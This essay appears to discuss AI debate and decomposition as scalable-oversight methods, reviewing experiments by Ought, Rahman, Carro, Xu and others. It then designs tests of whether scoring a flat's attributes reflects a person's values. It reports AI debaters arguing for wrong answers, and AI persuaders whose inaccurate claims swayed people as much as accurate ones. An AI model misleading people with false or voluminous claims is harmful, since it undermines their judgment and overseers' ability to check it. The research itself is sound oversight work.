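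Irving and Askell want to use debate where no other source of truth exists, because if there were one, developers could train a system on it directly. But without such a source, nobody can tell whether a debate reached the right answer. They therefore propose beginning with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges don't, then working towards questions about values.

Good test questions are hard to find because the wrong answer has to be plausible, the debaters have to know more than the judge, and the judge has to be able to check something. The dishonest debater also needs to be good at lying. Otherwise, the honest debater may win only because the opponent lies badly, which wouldn't be true of a trained AI system. In one informal trial on computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question, the honest debater didn't notice, and the judge believed the dishonest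 debater.

Debate only partly decomposes reasoning. It narrows a disagreement to smaller points, but the judge usually reads the whole exchange and gives one verdict.

### Ought's film reviews

Ought (2020) tried to do without that overall verdict. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of this argument, such as a subclaim with its quotations, but not the other steps or the review. If the judges found any step unlikely, the whole claim counted as false.

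The experiment covered 49 claims, 24 of them true. Judges who saw only the claim reached an accuracy of 55%. Adding quotations raised this to 65%, and adding subclaims as well raised it to 69%. But Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' answers after seeing the data, and chose different rules for each version. Under two other rules, the version with subclaims scored 59% and 55%. Calling every claim false would have scored 51%. Ought described the method's performance as brittle.

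The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One review called a film's activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which seemed to support the false claim that they were in high school. Other remarks showed that they were older, but these were scattered through the review and hard to fit into a short quotation. Another review's approval was clear from a whole paragraph, but no single sentence showed much of it. In both cases, a reader of the whole review could notice something that a judge who saw only one step could not.

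The standard was the opinion of an expert who had read the whole review, so it probably favoured whole judgment. The experiment suggests that judging step by step can beat guessing. It doesn't show whether judging step by step can beat whole judgment, because no group of ordinary readers judged the claims after reading the whole review.

### Recent experiments with human and AI judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI debaters argued about a text that the judges could not see. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly, compared with 60% in a simple baseline, and AI judges answered 76% correctly, compared with 48%. Much of the benefit may have come from the debaters' access to the text, since debate has helped less in studies where judges could read the text themselves.

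Two later experiments used claims that judges might already have opinions about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had 507 people judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Both experiments compared debate with advice from a single AI, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

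| Experiment | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, with groups voting by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Hearing both sides helped in both experiments, but hearing only one side didn't. Rahman and colleagues also found that judges with mainstream views moved away from the truth in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

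The gain in the newer experiment may look larger than it is. Its debate judges started about ten points below the people who had a single adviser, and below the 50% they could expect from guessing, so some of them might have improved anyway. The two groups' final scores differed by only about nine points. It is also easy for debate to do better than a single adviser who is wrong half the time. These results suggest that a second speaker protects people from a misleading one, but they don't suggest that debate is better than honest advice.

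AI judges benefited less consistently from debate. When not told what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps AI judges. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it, so neither model had to defend an answer it considered wrong. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Both conditions make sense, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

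*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests decomposition more directly. GPT-5-mini split the questions it was least confident about into parts. People answered the parts on which its confidence was below 80%, and the model combined the results. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and 10 on factual questions that required searching. It didn't rise on three sets of questions about deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model had split up what a conversation was about, which did little to show whether a speaker was lying. Judging deception may resemble judging the tone of a film review in this respect.

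The gains were measured on only about 30 questions from the set on long texts and 15 from the exam. People also saw the model's proposed answers to the parts, so the improvement may have come from those answers rather than from the splitting. When people instead saw the model's two most likely answers to the whole question, their overall accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) argues for more rigorous baselines in research on helping human judges. A suitable baseline here would give people the same information without splitting the question. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) considers it an open question which tasks people can usefully split.

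### From facts to values

Even if the method clearly worked on factual questions, it would tell Ana little about her values unless that success carried over to them. Carro and colleagues tested whether success carried over between statements on the same topic, which is a much smaller step. After a debate about one statement, they asked some judges about another, such as a different event in the history of supersonic aircraft. The judges were right 58.4% of the time, but the margin of error ran from 49% to 67%, so they may have been guessing. The score is close to the 57.6% for statements the debaters had actually discussed, and the researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the data are also compatible with no benefit.

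A better argument for carrying a result over from facts to values would show that whatever made the method work on facts is also present for values. Elasky and colleagues' two conditions can both hold when a critic says that Ana's table ignores the lorries, because the critic may know the street better than she does and she can check the claim. Neither condition clearly holds when the critic says that she has given light too little weight. Success on facts therefore supports using the method for the factual parts of her choice, but gives much less support to its verdict on how much each part matters.

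Some questions of value have partly known answers. Irving and Askell mention an experiment in which employers received otherwise identical résumés with names that suggested different races. Nobody knew whether a particular applicant deserved a reply, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter. Ana's verdict likewise shouldn't depend on which flat the agent happened to show her first. Supporters of either method could accept these tests, even though the tests assume something about values. A method that fails one has a serious fault, but passing proves little, since deciding by coin toss whom to answer would also pass the résumé test.

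Irving and Askell also hope that comparisons will carry over better than absolute scores, so that if one form of debate reliably beats another in experiments, it will also do better elsewhere. This is plausible for two similar forms of debate but harder to assume for decomposition, because its benefit in Xu and colleagues' experiment ranged from 25 points to nothing even among questions with known answers.

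### Why Ana's table cannot fail a transitivity test

Coherence tests don't need a right answer, because they check whether a person's verdicts fit together. The best-known one tests transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Ana's choices at the door could fail this test. Her table could not, because it gives each flat a number, and numbers are transitive:

if V(A) > V(B) and V(B) > V(C), then V(A) > V(C)

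This would be true even if Ana picked the weights at random, or scored each flat by the number of letters in its street name. If we compare the table with her choices at the door on transitivity, the table is therefore certain to get a perfect score before anyone collects data. This advantage doesn't come from decomposition, because the marks would also be transitive if Ana gave each flat a single overall mark out of 100.

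A fairer test would have her make a new table for every pair, with new scores and weights, so that her tables could contradict one another. Suppose her stable leaning is for A over B and B over C. As in the earlier example, an immediate verdict matches her leaning 80% of the time and a new table does so 85% of the time, with independent errors. Her three verdicts form a circle if only the one on A and C is wrong, or if only that one is right. The chances are

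immediate verdicts: 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.16

new tables: 0.85² × 0.15 + 0.15² × 0.85 ≈ 0.13

Tossing a coin for each pair would avoid a circle, and so pass the test, 75% of the time. A silly rule, such as always choosing the flat whose street comes first in the alphabet, can pass every time. If preferences ought to be transitive, a circle shows that at least one verdict is wrong, but a ranking without one may still not reflect what Ana values.

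Other coherence tests can reveal faults in the table. Suppose Ana splits the row for light into morning and evening light, and gives each flat its old score for light in both rows. The ranking should stay the same, since the flats haven't changed. With the commute-first weights, A won by 6.4 to 6.2. If she now gives the new rows 0.2 each, because 0.15 looks too small for something she cares about, and scales all the weights down to add up to 1, B wins by about 6.5 to 6.2. Researchers could test her overall judgment in the same way, by describing the same light in one sentence or in two.

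### Verdicts that survive opposing arguments

Another possible test is to give Ana a strong case for each flat and see whether she changes her verdict. This assumes that a verdict based on her values will be harder to change than one based on a passing mood. That is probably partly true, but someone could also pass the test by being stubborn, either ignoring every argument or refusing to change a number in her table.

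The test therefore needs arguments that should change her mind as well as arguments that shouldn't. If she hasn't heard about the lorries, a true report of them should count against flat B, while a false rumour that the landlord will brick up the kitchen window should not. Arguments might sway a judgment based on a table less than a first impression, because one about light affects only one row. That helps when the argument is bad, but it could also lead her to give a good argument too little weight.

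A conversation can change someone's opinion without improving it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed about 16,000 conversations, in most of which a human or an AI tried to persuade someone of a particular position on a British policy issue. AI systems changed opinions more than every group of humans tested, including elite competitive debaters, whom they beat by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who opposed the position before talking to an AI, 48% supported it afterwards.

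The AI systems' advantage seems to have come largely from how much they wrote. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

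These are mostly correlations, and people may have learned a lot from the accurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such conversations could leave people better informed. But if false claims persuade people about as well as true ones, an observer can't tell from a change of mind alone whether someone has moved closer to what they would think on reflection. Asking the person wouldn't settle it either, because people easily endorse the views they have just adopted.

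In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again. The effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human from 7.3 to 0.4. People may have recovered from a misleading argument or forgotten a good one, and the researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. Still, the decline is a reason not to treat Ana's verdict straight after an argument as her settled view. A fair test would present cases of equal length for both flats, so that the result doesn't depend on which side had more to say. It would also vary their order, check the facts, and ask her again several weeks later.

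### When the winner changes with the standard

Every test of values leans one way or makes assumptions, so it is sensible to use several standards and see whether the same method wins on all of them. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, shows how much this can matter. AI judges decided whether a reference text fully supported an answer, partly supported it or didn't support it. Some judges split the answer into claims and checked each one, while others assessed the answer as a whole.

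In one dataset, where the flawed answers left out half of what the reference contained, whole judgment was more accurate for all four models, by 7 to 16 percentage points. In another, the flawed answers repeated common misconceptions, and splitting the answer did at least as well as whole judgment for every model. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by a looser standard of completeness. By those labels, splitting did better for every model, although whole judgment had done better by the original labels.

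The way of splitting mattered too. Judges that split the reference text instead of the answer, then looked for each of its claims in the answer, beat whole judgment by 12.5 to 21.3 points on the dataset with omissions. For example, if every sentence in an estate agent's description of flat B is true but none mentions the lorries, checking each sentence will find nothing wrong, while checking the description against a list of what a tenant needs to know will reveal the omission. A bad result for one kind of decomposition therefore doesn't count equally against all kinds.

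### An experiment on choices like Ana's

The same approach could work for personal choices. Researchers could show several hundred people 12 pairs of furnished flats available for short stays, giving everyone the same facts about each flat. For each pair, participants would be randomly assigned to choose by first impression, to think for 40 minutes and give one overall verdict, or to spend the same 40 minutes scoring the flats' attributes in a table. They would pick the attributes themselves, because deciding what matters is part of the judgment being tested. Comparing the table results with the 40-minute overall verdicts would separate the effect of scoring attributes from the effect of taking more time.

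Before collecting any data, the researchers fix four standards, ideally with supporters of each method helping to choose them.

| Standard | How the researchers collect it | Likely tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated immediate verdicts | The majority of five quick choices on different days, excluding the first impression under test | Towards first impressions |
| Considered verdict without reasons | One choice after a week of visits and conversations | Towards whole judgment |
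| Considered verdict with reasons | A choice with a written explanation, after equally long cases for both flats | Towards the table |
| Later follow-up | Overall satisfaction after a week in each flat, measured then and three months later | Towards whole judgment |

In the follow-up, each participant stays in both flats from one randomly chosen pair, in random order. The stays would reveal little about anything that takes longer to matter, such as the strain of a high rent.

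A method could still influence the standards it is tested against. To detect this, the researchers collect the considered verdicts for half of the pairs before the participant uses the method, and for the other half afterwards. Suppose the tables match 70% of the earlier verdicts and 80% of the later ones, while the unhurried overall verdicts match 75% of both. Then the tables have probably changed what some people prefer. Earlier verdicts could also influence the tables if people remember them, so a result is most trustworthy when it appears in both orders.

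The people who write the cases for each flat and interview the participants shouldn't know which method recommended which flat. As a further check, a friend of each participant could judge which of two recommended flats suits the participant better. The friend would see the recommendations without scores or reasons, because friends might otherwise favour whichever recommendation looked more carefully prepared.

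The researchers would claim that the table is better only if it beats the unhurried overall verdict on all four standards, by a margin they set in advance. Even if the table really is better on all four, an experiment with an independent 80% chance of detecting each advantage would detect all of them only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time, so the study would have to be large. A split result would still show in which sense each method is better. Even four wins would leave idealized reflection untested, because every standard comes from actual people, who may share a mistake that more reflection would correct.

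Several results would count against decomposition:

- **The table does no better than the unhurried overall verdict on any standard.** Any advantage over first impressions would then probably come from the extra time, and scoring the parts would have added nothing.
- **The table wins only when participants have to write down their reasons.** The likely explanation would be the tilt of that standard.
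- **The table's lead disappears when participants divide the same attributes differently.** Its verdicts would then depend on how people happened to arrange the rows.
- **The table loses on repeated immediate verdicts, considered verdicts without reasons and later satisfaction.** For choices of this kind, it would be a worse guide to what people want, even if it helped them explain themselves.
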